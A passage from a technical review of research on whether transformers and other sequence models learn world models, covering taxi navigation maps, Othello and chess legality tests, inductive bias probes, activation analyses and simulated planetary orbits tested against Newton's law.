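Training data had an even clearer effect in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two transformers from an earlier study by Kenneth Li and others, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both did well on the older checks, but the championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of the models' moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of its games legally and the synthetic model 97%. A transformer can therefore come close to recovering a game's complete rules from move sequences alone.

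The group also tested eight language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements allowed only one arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights.

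These compression scores exaggerate how often the models were wrong. The researchers described the same state in two ways, then asked after each description whether up to five further statements were possible. A single mismatch between the two sets of answers scored 0. If a model got 16% of such questions wrong at random, its answers would match on all five only about 21% of the time. GPT-4's score is therefore compatible with 84% correct answers. A model with that accuracy would still be doing poorly on a puzzle with six possible arrangements, but it would be far from having no grasp of the state. All of these models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

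### How strict is the compression score?

The taxi version of the test is much stricter. Continuations to distant destinations are about 80 moves long, so 30 of them contain around 2,400 moves, and a pair of routes fails if even one of those moves falls below the cutoff after the other route. If such disagreements occurred independently at a rate of 3 in 10,000 moves, about half of all pairs would fail. A score of 0.50, like the random-walk model's, can therefore come from a model that treats the two routes alike on more than 99.9% of moves. When Vafa and colleagues used one-move continuations, the same model scored 1.00.

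The cutoff also matters. They repeated the tests on smaller samples with other values, and the random-walk model scored as follows:

| Cutoff | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low cutoff, the model accepts almost everything, so compression looks perfect and recall falls sharply. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every cutoff. This is true if coherence requires perfect scores on all three measures, but the random-walk model comes much closer to the true map at 0.0001 than at the cutoff that gives the headline figure of 0.50. The shortest-path model doesn't benefit in the same way, scoring 0.36 on compression and 0.29 on recall at 0.0001. The ranking of the models therefore holds,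 but the size of the random-walk model's shortfall depends heavily on the cutoff, which the researchers had to choose.

Balogh and Jelasity call the cutoff ad hoc and avoid it by testing only whether a model's chosen move is legal, while an opponent tries to force an error. In their chess experiments, the strongest opponent picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of their 24 models withstood it. A model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, although models trained on the larger datasets play legally more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. An opponent that plays the move the model ranks lowest, as in the taxi detours, was usually about as effective as one that moves at random. So a model that passes the detour test may still fail against an opponent that chooses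 moves likely to cause errors.

### A map inside the random-walk model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later examined the random-walk model's activations and found that it does contain a fairly good map. For each corner, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all corners, which gave each corner its own direction in activation space. They could then identify the taxi's position by finding the corner whose average was closest to the current activations. For 99.6% of corners, this worked at least 90% of the time.

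They then tested whether the model uses this position signal. They chose two corners that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at one corner, they subtracted that corner's direction from the activations and added the other corner's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model's next move changed to the one that would reach the destination from the other corner. This happened in 8% of cases when they used directions for random corners, and never without an edit.

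The model also represents the streets, though less completely. Beckmann and colleagues inserted a corner's direction, fed the model a legal move, and checked which corner's direction grew most. The correct next corner ranked first for 77% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93%.

This model still sometimes produces routes that leave the streets. The directions that represent its 4,516 corners lie mostly in a space of only 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true corner is weak, noise can make another corner's signal the strongest, and the model may choose a move that is legal only at that other corner. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations make up only 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the positions on rides like those used to reconstruct the map, and they account for 57% of the rides that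 leave the streets. This supports the explanation that many of the impossible streets appear because the model has the taxi's position wrong on a mostly correct map.

Losing track of the taxi's position does not explain all of the model's errors. Beckmann and colleagues also strengthened the correct position signal after every move, which in effect gave the model the taxi's location at each step. The share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. But success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69, so most of the failures on those two tests remained.

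Their analysis also changes what a low compression score means for this model. In 146 pairs of routes, they could read the correct shared corner from the activations at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. So the model usually recognizes that the two routes have met, and the problem arises later in the continuation. The test still correctly shows that the model's predictions depend on more than the current state, since the two histories lead to different probabilities further on. But it can't distinguish a missing map from a weak position signal, which would need different fixes.

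For the models trained on shortest paths, the internal evidence agrees with the 2024 conclusion. The same method reliably identified the position for only 13% of corners in the shortest-path model and 17% in the noisy-path model. Averaged over positions on rides, the method identified the correct corner 19% of the time in the shortest-path model, compared with 91% for a trained linear probe. The probe was trained specifically to find the corner, so it can detect faint signals in the activations. A high probe score was therefore weak evidence that these models had a usable map.

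### Scale, data and new training methods

Several groups have since tried to train models that navigate better. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 48 layers but only 88 million weights on the random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. They found that adding layers helped a lot, while widening them hardly helped at all.

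They also added a training goal called next-latent prediction. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't ordinarily have to summarize a route as a single state. In next-latent prediction, a small extra network has to predict the transformer's next internal summary from only its current summary and the next token. This pushes the transformer to put everything relevant about the past into the current summary. With this addition, compression was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training. When random detours were made at 75% of turns, validity was 95%, compared with 85% for ordinary training.

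Both results look much better than the 2024 model's 0.50 and 74%, but Teoh and colleagues only tested destinations up to 50 moves away, while the earlier tests went up to 100. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original compression test on models of both designs and got 0.52 with ordinary training and 0.56 with next-latent prediction, compared with 0.52 for the 2024 model, which has 1.5 billion weights. Most of the apparent gain in compression seems to come from the easier test. The gain on detours is better supported. When the lowest-ranked legal turn was forced at up to 75% of moves, the two smaller models succeeded 78% and 79% of the time, and the 2024 model 63%. A model with about one-seventeenth of the weights can therefore navigate more reliably, so the 2024 model's weaker performance was not due to having too few weights.

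New training goals help much less when the data are narrow. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on shortest paths to predict up to eight tokens ahead, with extra terms that tie its predictions to its later internal states. Compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14 and success with 1% detours rose from 0.69 to 0.73, but distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29. The random walks made a far larger difference in 2024 than any of these changes to the training goal.

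The chess results complicate the advice to train on random data. More data generally helped. Against an opponent that moved at random, models trained on random games made an illegal move in 95% of games after 500,000 training games and in 67% after ten million. But with ordinary next-token training, a model that Balogh and Jelasity trained on 16 million human games did better than the random-game models, making an illegal move in only about 39% of games against the strongest opponent. That figure rose to 86% when play started from positions reached by 60 random moves, so the model did well partly because it stayed in the kinds of position that people reach.

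They also found only a weak link between the board state that a probe reads and the legality of the model's next move. An opponent that chose moves to maximize the probe's error was usually far worse at forcing illegal moves than the strongest opponent. In models trained on the larger datasets, most of the illegal moves it forced were illegal even on the board as the probe read it. These findings seem to conflict with the taxi result, possibly because they probed only the last layer. In the taxi model, the position was easiest to read at layer 18 of 48, and edits worked best at layer 11.

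### The need to know the rules

All of these tests depend on prior knowledge of the rules. Vafa and colleagues consult the true map to find two routes that end in the same state, or a continuation that is legal from one corner but not from another. The chess method also works for rules too complex for a finite automaton, but it still needs a program that can list the legal moves. The compression test requires the least knowledge, because the tester only has to know that two histories lead to the same state. In some fields, people may know that without knowing the full rules.

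Even this is difficult with planets. Their positions and velocities vary continuously, so two different histories almost never end in exactly the same state, and an orbit has no list of legal next moves. So in their 2025 work on orbits, Vafa and a partly different team fine-tuned models on new tasks and compared the answers.

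## How can one test what a model assumes when it meets a new task?

Any set of examples fits many rules. Suppose a learner sees that 1 goes with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3, and has to predict what goes with 4. The rule y = x gives 4, while y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits the same examples and gives 10. A learner that answers 4 prefers straight lines. This preference is its inductive bias, which is what it tends to conclude when the data allow several answers.

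Vafa and colleagues (2025) used this idea to test whether a network has a world model. If a network has learned the true states of a domain, then after a few examples of a new task it should adopt a rule that depends only on the state. Their test, the inductive bias probe, fine-tunes the network on many small artificial tasks and checks whether its answers depend only on the state.

### The procedure on a line of five positions

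Their simplest world is a line of five positions. An agent starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it where it is. It can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5. A network trains on random sequences of legal moves and never receives the position itself. The probe then works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate for the state, here the agent's position.
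2. Flip a coin for each position to give it the label 0 or 1. Draw 100 histories of moves and label each one according to where it ends. Repeat this with new coin flips until there are 100 small datasets.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all 100 copies the same new histories and compare their answers.

Take three new histories. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, and "right, right, right" ends at position 4. Here are invented answers from four copies:

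| Dataset | Label of position 2 | Label of position 4 | Answer after right, right, left | Answer after stay, right | Answer after right, right, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

There is one mistake, the fourth copy's answer after "stay, right".

The first score, R-IB, measures the inductive bias toward respecting state, which is how often two histories with the same state get the same answer. The two histories that end at position 2 agree in three of the four datasets. Random answers would agree half the time, so the natural way to make 0 mean random and 1 mean perfect is to double the share that agree and subtract 1, which gives 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.

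The second score, D-IB, is the inductive bias toward distinguishing state. It measures how often histories with different states get different answers. The answers for the first and third histories differ in two of the four datasets, and those for the second and third differ in one, which averages 0.375. A perfect learner's answers would differ only half the time, because two coin flips match half the time. Dividing by 0.5 gives a perfect learner a score of 1 and makes the score here 0.75.

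A high R-IB or D-IB means little without the other score. A network that always answers 1 gets an R-IB of 1, since it never separates two histories with the same state, but its D-IB is 0. A network that answers at random gets an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1.

### Scores for five architectures

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on a transformer and on four kinds of network that keep a running summary of the past. A recurrent network (RNN) updates its summary with each token it reads and keeps nothing else of the past. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what enters and leaves the summary. Mamba and Mamba-2 update their summaries by a simpler rule.

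They tested the networks on the line and on Othello, where the state is the board. Each cell below gives two scores, first for a network that started the small tasks with random weights, then for one pretrained on next-token prediction.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.240 → 0.558 | 0.987 → 0.845 |
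| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.506 → 0.649 | 0.672 → 0.448 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.714 → 0.668 | 0.840 → 0.593 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.342 → 0.597 | 0.933 → 0.734 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.490 → 0.590 | 0.936 → 0.732 |

The paper has two versions with different Othello results. The pretrained models' top-ranked move was legal about 90% of the time in the version used for the table, and more than 99% of the time in the other.

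On the line, every pretrained model's top-ranked move was legal 100% of the time. But the transformer scored 0.483 and 0.677, while the LSTM scored 0.782 and 0.921. With the scaling above, the transformer's copies gave the same answer to two histories with the same position about 74% of the time, and the LSTM's copies did so about 89% of the time. All the networks did better on shorter lines.

The transformer's R-IB of 0.483 is better than it looks, since a copy that gave the right label 85% of the time, with purely random mistakes, would score 0.49. But random mistakes can't explain the transformer's D-IB of 0.677, because they would leave D-IB close to 1. D-IB was low because the transformer's copies gave different positions the same answer too often.

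D-IB is harder to interpret for Othello. On the line, 100 examples label each position about 20 times, so the correct answers are known. In Othello, many of the test boards probably never receive a label. A learner with perfect information about the board must still guess those labels, and it might reasonably guess the same label for similar boards. That would lower its D-IB, so 1 is not clearly the right target for Othello.

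The choice of openings also matters, because two Othello games picked at random rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A network that tracked only which squares had been played, and not the order, would then seem to track the board. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that all reach the same board with the same ten moves in different orders. Including every shorter beginning of these openings gave 2,100 inputs. But two five-move beginnings can still contain different squares, so a network that ignores the order would still do fairly well.

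This may explain why, in the table, a transformer with random weights scored higher on both measures than the one pretrained on Othello. Before training, a transformer is not very sensitive to the order of its inputs, so its outputs may have depended mostly on which squares appeared.

### Why the transformer trails on the line

A recurrent network has to store the agent's position in its running summary because it can't access earlier moves. It can then apply the same update after every move. A transformer can instead compute the position from the whole history each time, and it may learn a different method for each history length.

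In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with more than 200,000 training runs. In their main task, the network adds a sequence of numbers modulo m, which is like following an agent around a circle of m positions. For each network design, they searched for the smallest training set from which it could learn the task.

With m = 2, the task is to say whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. When the researchers gave only the final answers for sequences of up to 10 digits, a six-layer transformer needed 549 examples to learn the task and a one-layer LSTM needed 21. For sequences of up to 20 digits, the LSTM needed 64, and the transformer did not learn it even from about two million.

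To see whether a network reuses one method at every length, Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated a sharing factor:

κ = (sum of the examples needed to learn each length separately) / (examples needed to learn all lengths together)

A network that learns one update and reuses it should have a κ well above 1, because training at one length helps with the others. The LSTM's κ was well above 1 when it received only final answers, or a running total alongside each input. The transformer's κ was around 1 or lower in every format. In one case it was 0.28, so learning all the lengths together took over three times as many examples as training a separate network for each. Mamba's κ was slightly higher than the transformer's in two of the three formats, but much lower than the LSTM's. This roughly matches the results on the line, where both Mamba models scored between the transformer and the LSTM.

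The format of the task can reverse which network needs fewer examples, though. Ebrahimi and colleagues also had networks read the whole sequence before writing out all the running totals. For sums modulo 5 of up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed 1,700 examples and the LSTM about 68,000. The transformer could look back at the input and its own earlier totals, while the LSTM had to remember the whole sequence. When the LSTM gave each total as it read the number, it needed only 80 examples.

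The transformer's low score on the line is more likely to come from how it learns than from what it could represent. The sequences contain only legal moves, so the agent's position is 1 plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, and a transformer can count. A theoretical limit on transformers doesn't explain the score, because it concerns much harder tasks. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) illustrates this limit with the shell game, in which a player follows a ball while someone shuffles the cups. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for sequences of unlimited length.

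Recurrence does not guarantee success either. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that the most popular form of recurrence can't track state in general, though some other forms can. In a small test in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), a transformer trained on sequences of rearrangements of three objects learned those sequences but failed on new ones, while two recurrent designs worked on sequences of 1,000 rearrangements. Teoh and colleagues describe their next-latent prediction, which improved navigation in Manhattan, as a way to restore some recurrent bias to transformers.

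The transformer did not show the same disadvantage in the probe on Othello. Of the five pretrained networks, it had the highest R-IB, and the LSTM had the lowest D-IB.

### Grouping boards by their legal moves

A network whose answers don't track the true state may be tracking something coarser. Vafa and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks group together states that allow the same next moves. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow all three moves. A network that merged these positions could still predict every legal next move, as long as it detected when the agent was at an end. In Othello, too, different boards can allow the same moves.

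To test this, they split the pairs of histories with different states into those with the same legal moves and those with different legal moves, and computed D-IB for each group. If a network merges states with the same legal moves, D-IB should be low for the first group and high for the second.

| Pretrained network | Line, same legal moves | Line, different legal moves | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves |
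| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.580 | 0.845 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.447 | 0.448 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.445 | 0.594 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.734 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.548 | 0.732 |

The difference is in the expected direction in every case, although for the LSTM on Othello it is only 0.001 (0.091 in the paper's other version). The results show a tendency to group states by their legal moves. A network that grouped states purely this way would score 0 in one column and 1 in the other, and none of the networks is close to those scores.

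The grouping also can't explain the low overall scores on Othello. The transformer's overall D-IB was 0.593, almost the same as its score of 0.594 on pairs of boards with different legal moves. Pairs with the same legal moves must therefore be rare in the test, and the transformer often failed to separate boards even when their legal moves differed.

Another explanation is that states with the same legal moves also tend to be similar in other ways. Positions 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves, are on average 1.3 steps apart, while positions with different legal moves are on average 2.3 steps apart. A network that confused nearby positions would produce the same pattern on the line. Comparing positions 1 and 2 with positions 2 and 3 would help separate these explanations, because both pairs are one step apart but only the second pair has the same legal moves.

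Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the whole Othello board. Mamba models often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the true one. This fits the idea that the networks keep enough information about the board to find the legal moves. The evidence would be stronger if the legal moves matched more often than they do when the same number of squares are changed at random, since some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next.

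### Better performance with lower scores

A world model should help a network learn real tasks that depend on the state. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the Othello networks on three such tasks: predicting which color has more disks, whether black has more disks in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more disks along the edges.

Pretraining helped all five networks on all three tasks, but it lowered every network's D-IB on Othello. The conflict is clearest for the transformer. In the version of the paper with the stronger pretrained models, pretraining barely changed the transformer's R-IB (0.708 before, 0.703 after), while its accuracy at identifying which color had more disks rose from 0.754 to 0.956. In the other version, both of its probe scores fell while its accuracy rose from 0.798 to 0.889.

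The paper combines the two probe scores into one number, R-IB / (1 − D-IB). Across the ten networks, a higher combined score went with lower accuracy on the new tasks. The correlations calculated from the published scores are −0.45, −0.75 and −0.54 for the three tasks. The paper reports 0.44, 0.75 and 0.54, which match apart from rounding and the missing minus signs, and concludes that networks with better probe scores do better on the new tasks.

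The combined score partly explains these correlations, because its formula divides by a very small number when D-IB is close to 1. The RNN with random weights had an R-IB of 0.240 and a D-IB of 0.987, close to what random answers would give. Its combined score is 18.5, and the next highest of the ten is 7.7. Without this network, the correlations shrink to between −0.28 and −0.46. Ten networks of five designs, half of them without pretraining, are too few to establish a relationship in either direction, but the results don't support the claim that the probe predicts success on new tasks.

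Two differences between the probe and the tasks could explain the conflict. In the probe, each copy trains on only 100 labels. On the three tasks, the networks trained for 5,000 steps on sequences with a label after every move, so they had much more opportunity to use what they had already learned about the board. The labels also differ in kind. Counting disks means adding up the contents of separate squares, so a network that represents each square separately, even with some errors, has a good start. The probe labels each whole board by coin flip, regardless of what is on its squares, so training on those labels does little to favor using the board over the order of moves.

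A low score on the probe may therefore mean that a network doesn't use the state by default when it has few examples. The network could still contain information about the state that is useful for other tasks.

Fine-tuning can also fail to build on a good map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The network never received the coordinates, but its activations formed a recognizable map of the world. Park then fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using one kind of question at a time. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities in the other kinds of question too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. The experiment added places instead of tasks, so it doesn't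 test the probe directly, but it shows that results after fine-tuning depend on the fine-tuning task as well as on the map the network started with.

The probe's scores depend on its settings too. The number of labeled examples has a large effect, as these Othello scores for two pretrained networks show:

| Labeled examples | Transformer, R-IB | Transformer, D-IB | LSTM, R-IB | LSTM, D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
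| 10 | 0.843 | 0.284 | 0.838 | 0.302 |
| 50 | 0.707 | 0.541 | 0.693 | 0.409 |
| 100 | 0.668 | 0.593 | 0.649 | 0.448 |
| 500 | 0.549 | 0.796 | 0.710 | 0.457 |

The two networks look nearly identical with 10 examples. Both give almost every input the same answer, which raises R-IB and lowers D-IB. They look quite different with 500 examples, where the transformer separates different boards much better but also gives different answers for the same board more often. Changing the number of fine-tuning steps has less effect. At the longest setting, 500 steps, the transformer scores 0.680 and 0.620, close to its main results.

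### States that vary continuously

R-IB and D-IB require histories that end in exactly the same state, which almost never happens with planets. When exact matches are this rare, the probe compares how far apart a network's answers are with how far apart they should be.

Each small dataset again has 100 examples, but the labels are now numbers instead of coin flips. Each label is a weighted sum of the six numbers that describe the state, with random weights. (For each dataset, Vafa and colleagues try 50 sets of weights and keep the one whose labels best preserve the distances between states.) After fine-tuning 100 copies, they compare the answers to any two inputs x and x′:

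d(x, x′) = average over the copies of (answer to x − answer to x′)²

They then do the same for an oracle, which learns from the same labels but receives the true state. Its answers give a second distance, d*(x, x′). (The formal definition puts a minus sign in front of both distances and calls the results extrapolative predictability, so that higher values mean more similar answers.)

Finally, they sort the pairs into 20 groups by the oracle's distance and plot the network's average distance for each group. If the network generalizes as the oracle does, the points lie on the 45-degree line, where the two distances are equal. If the oracle's distance for a pair is 0.1 and the network's is 1.5, the network is separating inputs whose states are nearly the same, which corresponds to a low R-IB. If the oracle's distance is 2 and the network's is 0.3, the network is merging different states, which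 corresponds to a low D-IB. For a transformer trained on planetary orbits, the points lay far from the line.

The oracle shows that the labels can be learned from the state, which the scores for the line and Othello do not show. But a network whose points fall off the 45-degree line may still use the state. If fine-tuning produced answers that were all half as large as they should be, every distance would be a quarter of the oracle's, and the points would fall below the line even if the network ranked every pair correctly. Checking whether the network's distances and the oracle's put the pairs in the same order would reveal this.

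The probe depends less than a linear probe on how the researcher describes the state. Linear probes for Othello give different results depending on whether the researcher describes the disks as black or white, or as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. R-IB and D-IB are the same for both descriptions because they depend only on which histories share a state. This advantage is weaker in the continuous version, where describing a planet by its momentum instead of its velocity changes the weighted sums used as labels, and therefore the oracle's distances.

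The researcher still has to name the state, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation for finding out what a network really uses. The probe can compare candidates, such as the full board and the set of legal moves, but someone has to propose them. Where nobody knows the right state, a low score could mean that the network has learned nothing general or that the researcher has named the wrong state.

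## Does a transformer that predicts orbits use Newton's law?

The best-known result from the inductive bias probe concerns simulated planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer until it predicted orbits almost perfectly, then tested in three ways whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. It failed all three tests. One failure is less informative than the others, because that test requires the network to know each planet's mass, which can hardly be inferred from the planet's path.

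### Ten million solar systems

Each training sequence describes one simulated solar system with up to ten planets. The star has 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass, and each planet has between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of it. The orbits' semi-major axes, roughly their average radii, range from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the earth's distance from the sun. Vafa and colleagues matched the shapes of the orbits to those of known planets around other stars. Half of the sequences give positions every week and half every six months, and a marker at the start indicates which. Each sequence lists the positions of all the bodies one after another, for a total of 1,000 observations.

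To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide. They also tried continuous coordinates, which worked less well. Each position takes two tokens, and the ten million solar systems come to 20 billion tokens. The researchers trained a transformer with 12 layers and 109 million weights for 25 passes through the data.

The transformer learned to predict orbits very well, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues also let it continue orbits on its own and compared its mean squared error with those of two simple rules, one that always guesses the orbit's average position and one that repeats the planet's last position.

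| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average position | 7.5 × 10⁻² | 5.5 × 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ |
| Last position | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻² |
| Transformer | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The unit of length here is apparently 50 AU. If it were 1 AU, guessing the average position would be off by only about 0.3 AU, which is impossible for orbits that are mostly tens of AU across. With a unit of 50 AU, the transformer is typically off by 0.007 AU after one step, or half the width of a bin. After 100 steps it is off by about 0.3 AU, while the last-position rule is off by about 10 AU. The uncertainty in the transformer's 100-step figure is nearly as large as the figure itself, so a few badly predicted orbits probably account for most of the error. An earlier version of the paper by Vafa and colleagues used a model trained only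 on six-month intervals, and its squared error after 100 steps was 100 times smaller.

The way the researchers generated the orbits matters for what one can expect the network to learn. According to the paper's appendix, they solved Kepler's equation,

τ = E − e sin E

where e is the eccentricity, τ is an angle that grows steadily with time, and E is an angle that gives the planet's place on its ellipse. The star's mass matters only because it determines how fast τ grows. For a single light planet the result is the same path that Newton's law gives, but a program that solves this equation never computes a force. A network could reproduce the program perfectly and never compute one either.

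### Arrows toward the sun

The first test used the probe itself, with labels that were random weighted sums of the six numbers describing the state. The fine-tuned copies often gave very different answers for orbits in nearly the same state and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

The six numbers are presumably the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun, two numbers each, and the two masses. If the researchers summed them in their natural units, a planet's mass of at most 0.001 contributed almost nothing next to a position of perhaps 20 AU, and the labels depended mostly on the planet's position. If they first rescaled all six numbers to a similar spread, the planet's mass affected the labels as much as the other numbers did, and part of the network's error came from a quantity it had no way to determine.

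For the second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output the force vector on a planet. They used eight sequences of 1,000 observations, one for each planet of the real solar system, and supplied the true force at a random 1% of the points, or about ten per planet. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the network's predictions at the other points were poor. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes them as "all over the place."

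This test is easier than it sounds, because the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest one in each sequence had length 1. Newton's force on the planet is GMm/r². Dividing it by the largest force in the same orbit removes G and both masses and leaves an arrow toward the sun of length

(r_min / r)²

where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the sun. For the earth this length is always between 0.94 and 1. Even for Mercury, which has the most elongated orbit of the eight, it never falls below 0.43. The correct answer is therefore close to an arrow of fixed length that points at the sun.

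Getting this roughly right requires almost none of Newton's law, only the planet's position relative to the sun. A Keplerian model also includes that position, since the sun is at a focus of the ellipse, so the failure doesn't distinguish a Keplerian model from a Newtonian one. It suggests the more basic problem that the fine-tuned network could not extend even a simple function of position from a few points on an orbit to the rest of it.

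The test's oracle showed that the task was feasible with the labels provided. It kept a list of the labeled points with their true states. For a new point, it found the two labeled points with the closest states and averaged their forces, and the resulting force vectors were accurate. The oracle had no law of gravitation built in. It succeeded because similar states have similar forces and because it was given the true states.

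### Five formulas from one network

The third test is the source of the paper's most quoted result. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict only the size of the force, this time without scaling, so that the masses mattered. The data were 10,000 solar systems with one planet each, 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They then ran PySR on the network's predictions, giving it the true masses m₁ and m₂ and the true distance r. They did this for five samples of 1,000 test points, which they call galaxies. The right answer was

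F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where ∝ means "is proportional to." PySR returned a different formula each time. For the second and fifth samples, the formulas were

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ cos(cos(e^(m₂)))

Only two of the five formulas contain the distance, none contains both masses, and none has an inverse-square term. With the oracle, which again averaged the forces at the two most similar labeled states, PySR found Newton's law in all five samples.

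Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes the network as "a patchwork of heuristics." The Algorithmic Bridge goes further and infers from the five differing formulas that AI models are inherently ill-equipped to learn a robust set of laws.

The procedure does not support the claim about different laws. The appendix describes one fine-tuned network and one pool of 5,000 test points, from which the researchers drew each sample at random. The five galaxies were therefore random samples of the same kind of data. If PySR returns a different formula for each sample, the most likely reason is that no formula fits well, so small differences between samples determine which one it selects. That could happen whether the network uses several rules or a single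 rule with large errors. Fitting a formula to one sample and measuring its error on another would show whether the samples differ.

The formulas look like the result of a failed search. Whatever is inside the brackets, cos(cos(…)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, so it varies by less than a factor of two. The true forces vary by a factor of about two billion over the ranges from which Vafa and colleagues drew the masses and orbits. One of the two masses is also the planet's, which never exceeds 0.001, so whichever one it is, one of the two formulas above is practically a constant. In effect, PySR found almost no pattern in the predictions. The sines and cosines appear because the researchers allowed PySR to use addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponential and inverse. If they had allowed only arithmetic, the formulas would still have been wrong but would have looked much less absurd.

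The oracle shows that PySR finds Newton's law when the predictions are close to correct. The law takes about ten symbols, which is within the search's limit of 20. But the oracle's predictions were much more accurate than the network's, so its success does not show how much error the search can tolerate before it returns nonsense. A better control would add random errors as large as the network's to the true forces and run PySR on the result. If PySR still found the inverse square, the network's errors would have to be systematic. If it returned cosines, the five formulas would show only that the network's predictions were inaccurate. An error figure would show that more directly, but the paper does not give one for the predicted forces.

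### A mass that leaves no trace

A more serious objection to the third test is that the network receives only positions, and a light planet's mass cannot be inferred from them. Two planets could have identical position sequences and forces that differ by a factor of 10,000, and the network could not tell them apart however much physics it had learned. Yet the researchers count the law as recovered only if the regression finds both masses in it. This objection comes from an analysis of the published setup, not from a published critic.

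The oracle doesn't have this problem, because its state includes the planet's mass. Its success shows that the state determines the force, which follows from Newton's law, but not that the force can be worked out from the positions, as the network had to do.

The objection has limits, though. Suppose a network uses Newton's law perfectly but does not know the planet's mass. Training penalizes squared errors, so its best strategy is to assume the average mass, which for this distribution is about 0.00011 solar masses. It would then predict

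F = 0.00011 GM / r²

and PySR would find a clean formula, the star's mass divided by the square of the distance. The missing mass can therefore explain why a formula lacks one of the masses. It does not by itself explain why the inverse square is missing too.

The hidden mass could cause the failure indirectly. The labels depend on the planet's mass, which is effectively random given the network's inputs and has a spread almost twice its average. A network with 109 million weights can memorize such labels one orbit at a time, and this can distort its predictions for other orbits. Even a network that had learned the law of gravity perfectly might make erratic predictions after this fine-tuning. One could test this by repeating the fine-tuning with the planet's mass divided out of the labels, so that the network has to predict only M/r², which depends on nothing hidden from it. If the network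 still failed, the hidden mass could not be the reason.

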